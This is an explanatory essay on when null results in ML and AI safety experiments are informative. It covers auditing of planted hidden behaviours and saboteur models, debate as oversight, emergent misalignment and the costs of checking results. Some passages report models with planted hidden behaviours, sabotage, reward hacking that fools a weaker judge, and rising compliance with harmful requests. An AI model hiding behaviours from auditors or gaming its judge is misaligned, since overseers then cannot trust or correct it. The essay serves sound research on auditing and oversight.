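If the detection rate equals the false alarm rate, the Bayes factor is 1 and a null result provides no evidence. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models with hidden behaviors and five controls without them, then tried ten standard prompting attacks on all ten models. The attacks elicited the behaviors from both groups at indistinguishable rates, so an auditor who used only these attacks and found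 nothing would not have learned whether a model had a hidden behavior.

The detection rate is an estimate. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 35% to 93%, and so with a Bayes factor from about 1.5 to 14. To check a single null with a detector shown, with 95% confidence, to catch at least 90% of planted behaviors, the laboratory would have to train 29 models and catch the behavior in all of them.

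The detection rate also applies only to the whole procedure, including the people. In the sabotage experiment, a human auditor who read the agent's highest-scoring transcripts identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. The agent alone found only one saboteur. A laboratory that later runs the agent without the human can't use the three-out-of-three result to interpret a null. Treutlein and colleagues also limit their conclusion to saboteurs that don't try to hide.

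Planted models need to be checked for the planted behavior, because a detector cannot find a behavior that training failed to instill. Kane and colleagues filtered AuditBench models by how clearly each one showed its planted behavior before using them in another experiment. Suppose a laboratory skips this step, and three of its ten planted models never took on the behavior. A detector that catches six of the other seven would have a detection rate of 86% on the models that show the behavior, but only 60% on all ten.

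### Whether planted effects are too easy to find

Natural behaviors may be harder to find than planted ones, in which case the detection rate for planted behaviors overstates the rate for natural ones. Collins raised the same objection to the artificial pulses in Weber's case, and there is good evidence for it in language models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the internal activity of 33 specially trained models with that of the original models. The differences clearly revealed the purpose of the training, and the paper describes them as artificially strong compared with the effects of realistic training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason.

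The natural reply is to plant the behavior at several strengths and report the weakest one that the detector reliably finds. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe a simple way to adjust the strength. They blend the parameters of the trained model with those of the original:

blended model = (1 − q) × original + q × trained

At q = 1 the model has the full planted behavior, and at q = 0 it has none. The blend is meant to keep planted models realistic, but a laboratory could also run its detector at several values of q. It would have to measure how often each blend shows the behavior, since this may not fall in proportion to q.

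Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, audited five open models for benchmark contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. The audit compared each model's accuracy on the published wording of the questions with its accuracy on fresh rewordings, and found no sign of contamination. As a positive control, they then planted advantages of various known sizes in the recorded scores for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and counted how often the audit's main confidence interval detected them.

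| Questions audited | 2-point advantage | 5 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 200 | 22% | 56% | 95% | 100% |
| 800 | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The real audit used 200 questions per benchmark, so it could reliably detect a ten-point advantage on GSM8K but would often miss a five-point one. The stricter preregistered rule for claiming contamination would have caught a ten-point advantage only 5% of the time. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) concludes that a null result from such an audit can be interpreted only alongside the audit's measured sensitivity.

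Those simulations assumed that contamination helps only with the published wording. To test this, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models on 100 leaked questions each, repeating the training with four seeds. Compared with accuracy on questions they had not leaked, accuracy on the leaked questions rose by an average of 25 points for the published wording and 19 points for rewordings the models had never seen. The audit measures only the difference between these gains, about 6 points. For one model, the leak raised accuracy by 18 points, but the measured difference was −3, so the audit would have reported no contamination. The simulations had correctly measured the audit's statistical sensitivity, but their planted scores rose only for the published wording, whereas real leaks also raised scores on rewordings.

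Positive controls must therefore vary the method of planting a behavior as well as its strength. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted the same behaviors by different methods and adjusted the training so that the models showed them about equally often. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe the internal activity of other models, identified the behavior 41.1% of the time in models trained on it directly, but only 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model with the planted behavior. A laboratory should report the weakest strength it detected for each planting method, and give most weight to the result for the method that makes the behavior hardest to detect.

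Planting a behavior can also make it harder to find. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published models with a gentler method, the models recovered some of the general ability that the original training had damaged. In the models that recovered most, a common tool for reading a network's internal activity also improved most at revealing the planted rule. A low detection rate may reflect damage to the planted models rather than a weak detector.

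Known natural behaviors avoid the objection. Kane and colleagues tested their detector on one. Their method trains a small share of a model's adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected behavior, on the theory that a model that already has the behavior needs less training to show it openly. An earlier large-scale search had found prompts that make a Qwen model claim to have run code that it never ran, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 5% of the parameters produced 64% of the full effect for the false claims about code and 0% for the other two behaviors. Few such cases exist, though, and an earlier method was able to find all of them.

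## Experiments that are too small or too short

Suppose the researcher has searched the settings, run enough seeds and shown that her code can detect a planted effect. A colleague can still object that her model was too small or that she stopped training too soon. She addressed the other three explanations at her original model size, but to answer this objection she has to train bigger models for longer.

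### What a larger repeat costs

The computation needed to train a language model grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of training data, since every piece of text has to pass through the whole network. Training a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the data therefore needs about a hundred times as much computation. If the researcher's overnight run cost $50, that larger run would cost about $5,000, and another tenfold increase in both would bring the cost to about $500,000. Training the same model on ten times the data costs only about ten times as much, so it is usually cheaper to check whether an experiment was too short than whether it was too small.

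She would also have to redo some of her tuning, because the best settings change with size, as Wen and colleagues found for optimizers. No size would settle the question conclusively, because even if she gets another null result with a hundred times the compute, her colleague can still ask her to test another size.

By the same rule, a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the data, takes 1% of the original run's compute. Anyone already running a large experiment can add two smaller models, a tenth and a hundredth of the size, with the data scaled down to match, for about 1% more compute.

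### How an effect can be missing at small scale

An effect may depend on several abilities that a small model has only in part. The researcher's baseline refused 143 of 200 harmful requests, so a new method could add at most 57 refusals. Suppose the method produces a refusal only if the model recognizes that the request is harmful, recalls the relevant rule and applies it. A small model that manages each step 30% of the time manages all three 2.7% of the time (0.3³), so the method adds about 1.5 refusals. A larger model that manages each step 90% of the time manages all three 73% of the time, so the method adds about 42.

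Each ability has tripled, but the gain has grown 27-fold. With a spread of 6 refusals between seeds, the larger model's gain of 42 would stand out in a single pair of runs, while the small model's gain of 1.5 would take about 251 runs per arm to detect. The small model does show the effect, but hardly anyone would fund that many runs to detect it.

A small model may also lack the problem that the method is supposed to fix. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell et al., 2023) tested whether models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, give less biased answers when a prompt tells them to. One test described a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi by phone and asked which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer was that there wasn't enough information to tell.

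Up to 13 billion parameters, the models showed almost no bias on this test, so an instruction had little to correct. From 22 billion, they began to rely on stereotypes, and the instruction began to help. At 175 billion, it cut the bias score by about 43%, and by 84% if the model first wrote out how to avoid bias.

The threshold depended on the test. When the models chose pronouns for people in various occupations, the instruction again reduced stereotyping only at 22 billion parameters or more. When they advised a law professor on which students to admit to a class, the instruction made no visible difference below 52 billion.

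Using a large model was not enough to reveal the instruction's effect on the admissions test either. The models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. After 50 steps of RLHF, the largest model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white ones, with or without the instruction. After 600 steps, the instruction removed the gap, and after 1,000 it made the model 10 points more likely to admit Black students. An experiment on only the 50-step model would have found that the instruction had no effect.

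An earlier experiment reported a null result using a model with 345 million parameters. Ganguli and colleagues think their larger models and use of RLHF explain most of the disagreement, but they also used a different bias test, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes the threshold of 22 billion parameters, which is best read as specific to one family of models and its training.

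### Learning that arrives a thousand times later

The best-known effect that appears late in training is grokking. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of about 400,000 parameters on tables of arithmetic, such as division modulo 97, in which only the remainder after dividing by 97 counts. The network saw half of the entries and had to fill in the rest. It got nearly all of its training examples right within 1,000 steps, but needed close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. At step 100,000, the limit for most of their experiments, it had barely begun to improve on that half.

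Someone who stopped at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had memorized its examples and had not learned division. Watching the trend would not have helped, because the loss on the unseen entries kept rising between about step 100 and about step 100,000 before it fell.

Such a long delay is a property of particular set-ups, though, so the researcher does not have to train everything for a thousand times as long. Power and colleagues switched off weight decay in that run to emphasize how late the improvement can come. The delay also depends strongly on the amount of data. On a related task, each further 1% of the data they removed lengthened the median wait by 40–50%, so removing 5% would make it five to eight times as long. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

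The grokking experiments also included null results. Power and colleagues reported that for some formulas, such as x³ + xy² + y, the network did not learn to fill in the missing entries within the allowed number of steps, even when it was trained on 95% of the table. They could not know whether it would have learned with more steps.

### Debate, and what changed between the null and the positive results

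A null result from a small or early experiment can have causes other than scale, even if later experiments with stronger systems succeed. Research on debate shows how hard it is to tell which cause was responsible. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, who may be a person or another model, decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

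The first tests of debate used people in place of the AI systems and found that it did not help judges. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counterarguments. Judges who read them did slightly worse than judges who did not, though the difference was not significant. The second paper concludes that debate does not help with reading comprehension but might still help elsewhere, for instance on highly technical tasks.

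A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found a benefit from debate with questions from the same collection. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a benefit with language models as debaters. In the table, a consultant is a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time.

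| Experiment | Who argued | What the judge saw of the story | Correct with debate | Correct without debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People | All of it, for a limited time | 72.2% | 74.8% (excerpts but no arguments) |
| Michael and colleagues | People | Only quotes | 84% | 74% (consultant) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | Only quotes | 78% | 80% (consultant) |
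| Khan and colleagues, human judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Only quotes | 88% | 78% (consultant), 60% (no help) |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo | Only quotes | 76% | 54% (consultant), 48% (no help) |

People wrote the arguments in the first two rows, so model size cannot explain why the result changed. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judges, let them question the debaters, and let each debate run until the judge ended it. They recruited most of their debaters from a university debate team. They also changed the baseline from a judge who could look at the story to a consultant who misleads the judge half of the time, which is easier to beat.

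Stronger debaters probably explain part of the difference between the two experiments with language models. Khan and colleagues used a newer model and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. They also found that the judge chose correctly more often as the debaters became more persuasive, and this trend is better evidence than one success. With consultants, the trend reversed. But the judges depended on the debaters for every fact about the story, and a software tool confirmed that the quotes were real.

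*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks. On tasks without hidden text, most of the benefit disappeared, and debate had little or no advantage over a weaker judge answering the question directly. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work.

### Where debate stands in 2025 and 2026

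Recent results are still mixed, but some of the reasons are becoming clear. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, showed people a model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. This helped when the model's answer was wrong but gave no overall advantage. They also reanalyzed an earlier experiment that had more optimistic results for people assisted by a model, and found that the people had probably contributed knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, so an experiment that is too small can also produce a positive result.

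In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and had no detectable effect for the other two. The size of the debaters does not explain the difference, because on the same programming problems a debater with 122 billion parameters raised the score by 14 points, while one with 120 billion raised it by only 1.4, which was not significant.

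Two other measurements did distinguish the pairs where debate helped from those where it didn't. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Because they had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this as a well-supported hypothesis rather than a law.

Other benefits of debate appear only in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. The model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When they also trained it to criticize its own solutions in front of the judge, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near there.

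Training with debate took longer to reach its peak because it used a quarter of the learning rate and half of each batch went to training the critic. A comparison that stopped early would probably have favored training without debate. Longer training alone would not have revealed the benefit, because debate also needed a limit on the length of the critiques. Without that limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more.

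The newest experiment with people is encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a consultant did not help. The debaters had no hidden text to draw on. Results for model judges were inconsistent. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant.

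The 2022 conclusion that debate does not help with reading comprehension was too broad. Concluding that debate works with stronger models would also be too broad, because the judge, the hidden information and the baseline all affect the result.

### When the limit is in the data

Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing code with security holes, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, seemed to need a very large model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared 13 models trained on insecure code. The largest, with 671 billion parameters, changed most, while the smallest, with 4 and 8 billion, hardly changed. The paper infers that a model needs some minimum capacity for the effect.

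Insecure code is a fairly weak way to cause emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained GPT-4o on either insecure code or incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The incorrect advice caused more misalignment than the code in every subject. Since the model was the same, its size cannot explain the difference.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also cites an experiment by Chua and colleagues in which training on medical data gave a 32-billion-parameter model a misalignment rate of about 42%. Insecure code had produced almost no effect in models up to that size. A researcher who had tested only insecure code would have attributed the weak effect to model size, when much of the cause was the training data. Size matters too, since the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0–9% on the medical data. But other data might produce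 the effect in smaller models, so that low result isn't final either.

### What a trend across sizes can support

Testing models of several sizes is much more informative than testing one. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment in which models trained repeatedly on their own answers to harmful requests, with a fixed cue, "Excellent", added. The smallest of six models from one family, with 0.6 billion parameters, complied with harmful requests less often after the training. The change in compliance rose with each increase in model size, and at 32 billion parameters compliance had risen by 64 and 65 points on two benchmarks. Someone who tested only the smallest model would have reported that the procedure is harmless or slightly beneficial.

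Six results in perfect order are unlikely to be luck, because if size made no difference, the effects would fall in increasing order in only 1 of 720 experiments (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). With three sizes, this would happen in 1 of 6 experiments, which is too often for the order to be reliable evidence. At least four sizes are needed to bring the probability below the conventional 5%, to 1 in 24.

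A convincing trend across model sizes is good evidence about sizes between those tested, and reasonable evidence about the next size up if the models differ in little else. A trend across models from different developers is weaker evidence, because the models also differ in data and training. Among the 13 models trained on insecure code, size explained 45% of the variation, and the models above 200 billion parameters accounted for most of the trend. One model with 20 billion parameters became better aligned.

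A trend can also appear because the settings suit some model sizes better than others. Qiu and colleagues give this as the main explanation for Muon's shrinking advantage.

Flat trends are the most tempting to extrapolate, and the extrapolation can be badly wrong. If Ganguli and colleagues had stopped at 13 billion parameters, they would have seen a flat line on the stereotype test across five model sizes spanning a sixteenfold range. The effect appeared at the next size, which takes about three times as much compute to train if the data grow in proportion. A null result supports a claim only about the size or range of sizes tested, not about larger models.

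### "It will work at scale"

This caution is easy to abuse, because the defender of a failed method can always ask for a larger model, just as they can always ask for more tuning. The defender spends nothing by asking, but the skeptic has to spend a hundred times as much to test each new size as they spent on the last one.

The defender should therefore have to make a prediction that could fail. The simplest kind specifies a size and an effect, for example "at ten times the parameters and data, the method will gain at least 12 refusals". If a sound experiment at that size rules out a gain of 12, the defender has lost the argument. They can still propose a larger size, but after a failed prediction, other people can reasonably decline to pay for the next test.

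If the named size is too expensive to test, the defender can point to a trend across smaller sizes. They should say in advance how many sizes to run and how steeply the effect should rise. This approach misses abilities that appear suddenly, because they show no trend at smaller sizes. A defender who expects a sudden jump should explain what the small model lacks, so that someone can measure it directly.

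The researcher could do this with the model she has. If her method requires the model to recognize a harmful request, recall a rule and apply it, she can test each step separately. If the small model manages each step 90% of the time, its size is unlikely to explain the failure. If it manages each only 30% of the time, the objection is plausible, and she can check whether the three rates rise in slightly larger models before paying for a much larger one.

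Elasky and colleagues suggest that laboratories run a similar check before using debate, measuring whether the critic judges solutions better than the judge does and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. If both conditions hold and debate still does not help, its defenders can no longer blame weak models.

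## Adding up the cost and deciding when to stop

Suppose the researcher repeats her comparison with three seeds per arm, for a total of six runs, again finds no difference, and reports that the method does not work. A colleague who wants to rule out all four rival explanations can estimate the work required from the figures in the earlier sections. The estimate is only illustrative, because the actual amount of work depends on the method, the noise and the smallest effect of interest.

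| Stage | Explanation it tests | Runs | Cost in small runs | Cost at $50 per small run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try 59 settings per arm | Poor settings | 118 | 118 | $5,900 |
| Repeat each arm's best setting on 69 new seeds | Chance | 138 | 138 | $6,900 |
| Train four models per arm with ten times the parameters and data | Scale | 8 | 800 | $40,000 |
| Total | | 264 | 1,056 | $52,800 |

The first two stages take 256 runs, about 43 times as many as the original study. The eight larger runs use as much compute as 800 small ones and bring the total to about 176 times the original. The table omits positive controls for the code because they take minutes, or a run or two at most. It also omits the hours people spend reading code and choosing search ranges.

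The 138 seed runs are the easiest part to reduce. If the colleague wants to rule out a difference of 12 refusals rather than 3, five runs per arm are enough, which cuts the first two stages from 256 runs to 128.

The scale stage is much weaker than the other two. With four large models per arm, the colleague can detect a gain of about 2σ but cannot rule out a small one, and has to assume that the best small-model settings still suit the larger model. Repeating the full 256-run check at the larger size would cost $1.28 million, as much as 25,600 small runs.

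A researcher checking a null result has to complete every stage only if none of them overturns it. If the search finds a setting that seems to work, he can confirm it with about a dozen more runs and stop at around 130 in total. True nulls therefore take the most runs to check.

### Which check comes first

A bug in the code would make all 264 runs worthless, so the positive controls have to come first. The search has to come before the seed and scale stages because both use the best setting it finds. If the colleague instead ran every setting on every seed, he would need 59 × 69 × 2 = 8,142 runs, and most of them would go toward measuring bad settings very precisely.

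Cost is another reason for this order. Breese and Heckerman (2013), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, studied how to repair a faulty device, such as a printer, as cheaply as possible. If each part has probability p of being at fault and costs c to check, checking part A before part B costs c_A + (1 − p_A)c_B on average, because the repairer pays for the second check only if A is sound. Checking B first costs c_B + (1 − p_B)c_A. A should therefore come first if p_A/c_A is larger than p_B/c_B, and the same rule orders any number of parts.

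Suppose exactly one of the four explanations is correct, each is equally probable, and the controls take two runs. Starting with the check that needs the least compute and ending with the one that needs the most takes 360 small runs on average, while the reverse order takes 963. Testing scale before searching for better settings would make sense only if scale were almost seven times as probable an explanation as poor settings.

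Breese and Heckerman assume that the device is broken and has a single fault. A null result may come from several faults, or from none if the method really does not work. If there are none, the colleague has to run every check whatever the order, so he loses nothing by starting with the ones that take the least effort.

A quick check can be worth doing first even when another fault is more probable. *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, an essay on planning uncertain projects, compares a 30-minute task that has a 10% chance of failing with a four-hour task that has a 60% chance. Doing the short task first saves more time on average, 24 minutes against 18, because if it fails, the researcher can skip the four-hour task. The essay also shows that the better order can reverse if failures come to light partway through a task. Such estimates are rough, so they are most useful when the ratios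 of failure probability to time or money differ widely, as they do between a control that takes minutes and a $40,000 scale test.

### Why the winning setting needs new seeds

The colleague has to discard the search scores once he has picked a setting. If 59 settings are equally good, the highest of their 59 scores will be about 2.3σ above the average by luck, which is 14 refusals when σ is 6. Comparing that score with an ordinary baseline run would show a large gain where none exists.

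METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in 2026 when it asked AI agents to shorten the training time of NanoGPT, a small language model. Each agent's log recorded its best score so far, and every log showed progress. METR then did at least 40 reruns of each solution reported as progress. In the reruns, the gains from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, and the speedups from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were about 1% and 1.5%.

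Luck can also make the search pick the wrong setting. Suppose three of the 59 settings give a true gain of 12 refusals and the other 56 give none. With one run each, the highest-scoring of the 56 will beat all three about a quarter of the time. The colleague would then spend 138 runs testing a setting that gives no gain. He can prevent most such mistakes by rerunning the top five settings of each arm on four new seeds, which adds 40 runs, and choosing the winner from those.

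### What it costs to confirm a success

If the researcher had instead reported a gain of 12 refusals, her colleague would need to run only her stated recipe and the baseline. He wouldn't have to search for a setting, because she would have already given it. Four runs per arm would cost $400, or $600 with the six per arm that a small-sample correction requires.

The same is true of a NanoGPT speedup. A training run takes less than two minutes on eight processors, so 40 repeats take less than an hour and a half. METR points out that other successes are expensive to verify. Confirming a better way of pretraining the largest models may take millions of dollars of compute, since nobody can observe the gain without training one. To verify a claim to beat the best possible baseline, the colleague also has to search through the baseline's settings, which adds 59 runs.

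### Fifty-one changes to the Transformer

Few researchers run all of these checks on one negative result, let alone on dozens. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, came closer than most. The Transformer is the network design behind most language models, and practitioners had adopted few of the many improvements researchers had proposed. To find out why, Narang and colleagues built 51 modified versions in one codebase and compared each with a standard Transformer of 223 million parameters.

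They trained every version once in full and five times for an eighth as long, to measure how much results varied between runs. They then tested each one on language understanding, summarization, question answering and translation. Pretraining alone took about as much computation as 80 full runs.

Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped tended to be small changes, such as a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies between its layers), or to use more parameters or computation. Other helpful modifications had been developed in the same codebase.

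Narang and colleagues then went through the rival explanations themselves:

- Unusual code. They thought this unlikely, because a co-inventor of the Transformer had written their implementation and other teams had achieved leading results with it.
- Unsuitable tasks. They answered that their tasks covered most of the Transformer's common uses in language processing.
- Poor settings. They had deliberately kept the settings fixed, apart from a different optimizer for a few versions. As a test case, they tried 25 configurations of one modification, the Universal Transformer.
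- Coding errors. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to review the code. Six replied, and all six said it was correct.

They concluded that many modifications probably do not carry over from one codebase or task to another.

There is strong evidence that the poor results weren't due to chance. The baseline's loss varied by only about 0.005 between the short runs, and many modifications did worse than the baseline by at least ten times that amount. The evidence against poorly chosen settings as the cause is much weaker. Tuning reduced the Universal Transformer's loss from 2.40 to 2.265, which closed about three-fifths of its gap to the baseline's 2.182. If the 25 configurations tried had been random draws, they could still have missed good settings occupying up to 11% of the search space. The other 50 versions had no comparable search for better settings.

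Narang and colleagues gave two reasons why tuning would not have changed their conclusion. The first was that a truly useful modification should work without careful tuning. This is a reasonable standard for practitioners, but it narrows the claim to "does not help with standard settings". The second was that if settings were the problem, at least a few modifications would have happened to suit the settings used, yet very few did well. But if each of the 51 modifications worked in 5% of the search space, only two or three would be expected to do well, so a handful of successes could mean either that most modifications don't help or that they needed different settings.

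Narang and colleagues also left it partly unresolved whether their code implemented the modifications correctly. Half of the inventors they contacted did not reply, and a review by the inventor is weaker evidence than reproducing the inventor's published gain. Some of the successful modifications came from the codebase used for the tests, which might mean that the others lost some detail when they were reimplemented. The team also did not test a second model size.

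### What a later study found

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They trained 20 configurations, a baseline and 19 modifications, at 1.2 billion parameters, and trained 13 of these again at 3 billion. They judged the models mainly by average accuracy on 12 tests rather than by loss. This mattered for Sigmoid Attention, whose loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's but whose accuracy was 16 points lower.

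At the smaller size, two modifications beat the baseline after a correction for testing 19 at once. One of them, HybridNorm, then failed to train at the larger size with any of three seeds. Zhao and colleagues concluded that most of the modifications they tested do not transfer, in agreement with the 2021 study. Today's standard baseline does include two of the small changes that Narang and colleagues had found helpful, the SwiGLU activation and RMS normalization.

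The new negative conclusion is less secure than it looks, because most modifications had one run each and the correction for 19 tests made the test hard to pass. Given the measured spread of about 0.2 points between seeds, a modification needed a true gain of roughly 0.8 points for an 80% chance of passing. Seven modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size also completed training at the larger one. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, although six had not passed the corrected test.

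These six may be false nulls. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger baseline only once, and an unlucky baseline run would make all seven look better at once. Training the baseline with a few more seeds would help to distinguish these explanations. The team calculated that, at the smaller size, getting three seeds for each of four borderline modifications would take eight more runs of about 16 hours each on eight processors, and wrote that this was "beyond this study's budget".

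They also didn't tune the settings for each modification, because that would bring back the differences in effort that they wanted to remove. Both studies therefore support the claim that most of the tested modifications bring little visible gain under a standard recipe, but neither shows that the modifications cannot work.

### When further checking stops being worthwhile

Checking has to stop somewhere, and the sensible place depends on what people will do with the answer. Health economists have a standard way to work this out. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines the expected value of sample information, which for a proposed check is:

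value of the check = expected payoff of deciding after the check − expected payoff of deciding now

The value of a check is the expected payoff of deciding after it minus the expected payoff of deciding now. The payoff of deciding now is that of the best option on current evidence. To find the payoff of deciding after the check, the checker works out the best option for each possible result, then averages the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result. If no result could change the decision, the check is worth nothing, even if the answer would be interesting. The checker should continue only while the next check is worth more than it costs.

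*A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* applies this rule repeatedly during a clinical trial, each time using the data collected so far. It also counts what patients gain or lose while the trial runs, since they keep receiving the current treatment. A research team should likewise count the losses from delay.

Suppose the refusal method, which is cheap, would be worth $10,000 more to the team than its next idea if it works. After one failed run, with four risks of 16% each and even prior odds, the method still has about a 34% chance of working. The chance that it works and that a bug alone caused the failure is about 6.5%. Checking for such a bug is therefore worth about $650 on average, and the controls cost $100, so the team should run them.

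If the controls reveal no bug, the chance that the method works falls to 30%. Even a perfect check would then be worth at most $3,000. The settings search costs $5,900, so the team should stop and record the result as inconclusive. The search could be worth running only if the method were worth about $20,000 or more.

Suppose a company has changed how it trains a model, and a small experiment detected no drop in refusals. If the company releases the new model, it will gain $1 million if the change is harmless and lose $9 million if it is harmful. After the null result, the company estimates a 5% chance that the change is harmful. The expected payoff of releasing now is 0.95 × $1 million − 0.05 × $9 million, or $500,000, so without further evidence the company would release the model.

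Suppose the full $52,800 check would detect a harmful change 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 5% of the time. The company would hold the model back after an alarm and release it otherwise:

- A harmless change passes and earns $1 million: 0.95 × 0.95 × $1 million = $902,500.
- A harmful change slips through and loses $9 million: 0.05 × 0.20 × $9 million = $90,000.

The expected payoff is now $812,500. The check is worth $312,500, about six times its cost, so the company should pay for it. If the model passes, the chance of harm falls to about 1.1%. Even a perfect further check would then be worth at most about $99,000, so the company should turn down any that costs more.

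Even if the two null results come from equally careful experiments, the team should stop after $100 of checks and the company should pay for the full set, because the company would lose far more by being wrong.

All these inputs are guesses, and someone who wants to stop can choose guesses that favor stopping. Calculating the break-even value, such as the $20,000 above, reduces this problem because colleagues only have to agree on whether the method is worth more than that.

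Similar reasoning helps a whole field choose which results to check when resources are scarce. *Deciding what to replicate* (Isager, van Aert and colleagues, 2020) reports that a €3 million Dutch program for replication studies could fund only around 10% of proposals each year. It defines a claim's replication value by how valuable it would be to be certain about the claim and how uncertain it is on current evidence. By this definition, a null result is worth checking if it is uncertain and many people rely on it, but it can stay unverified if checking it would not change what anyone does.

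### What to record with a negative result

The original researcher can cut the colleague's bill considerably by saving information she already has.

| What she records | What it costs her | How it helps the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Every setting she tried, with its score, the ranges and how she drew the settings | A log file | He does not repeat those runs |
| The score of every seed in each arm | A few lines | He can estimate σ and plan the number of runs |
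| Results of the positive controls, including the smallest planted effect she detected | Minutes, or a run or two | He knows what the experiment could have detected |
| Any departure from the published version of a method | A paragraph | He can see which method she actually tested |
| Conditions under which to retry | A sentence or two | He knows when the result may no longer hold |

If her log contains 30 random settings per arm from a space the colleague accepts, he needs only 29 more per arm to reach 59. That saves him 60 runs, or $3,000. She should mark any settings she picked by hand, because the figure of 59 assumes random draws. Without her seed scores, he has to guess σ, and if he guesses half its true value, he will plan only a quarter of the runs he needs.

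Zhao and colleagues show how useful a note on departures from the original method can be. Their results for a modification called HyperConnections fell below the baseline by almost ten times the spread between seeds. But they explain in an appendix that they built a simplified version, leaving out part of the original design that their shared code could not support. A reader can tell from that note, without training anything, that the result is weak evidence about the full method.

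*Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* takes a stricter view of what deserves publication. It argues that someone who writes "I tried X and it didn't work" may have tried only 0.1% of the possible implementations of X, and that a negative result is worth publishing mainly if it explains the failure. An explanation is the most valuable thing to include because it can rule out many implementations at once. But a log of failed settings saves the next person money even if nobody knows why those settings failed.

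The retry conditions should be specific enough to check, such as "Retry when a model recognizes at least 90% of these harmful requests; ours recognized 30%." Anyone with a newer model could then measure its recognition rate in an afternoon.

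## A disputed negative result in AI safety: sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, reported that sparse autoencoders, one of its main tools, had failed a practical test. The team and much of its field had invested heavily in them. The report listed the repairs the team had tried and how little each had helped. Other groups reported failures of the same tool at about the same time. Later checks found that some of those failures were smaller than first reported, while another had become larger by the time it was published.

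### Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and steering

At each of its layers, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret, because one number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that rewrites an activation list x as a far longer list z, in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

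z = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

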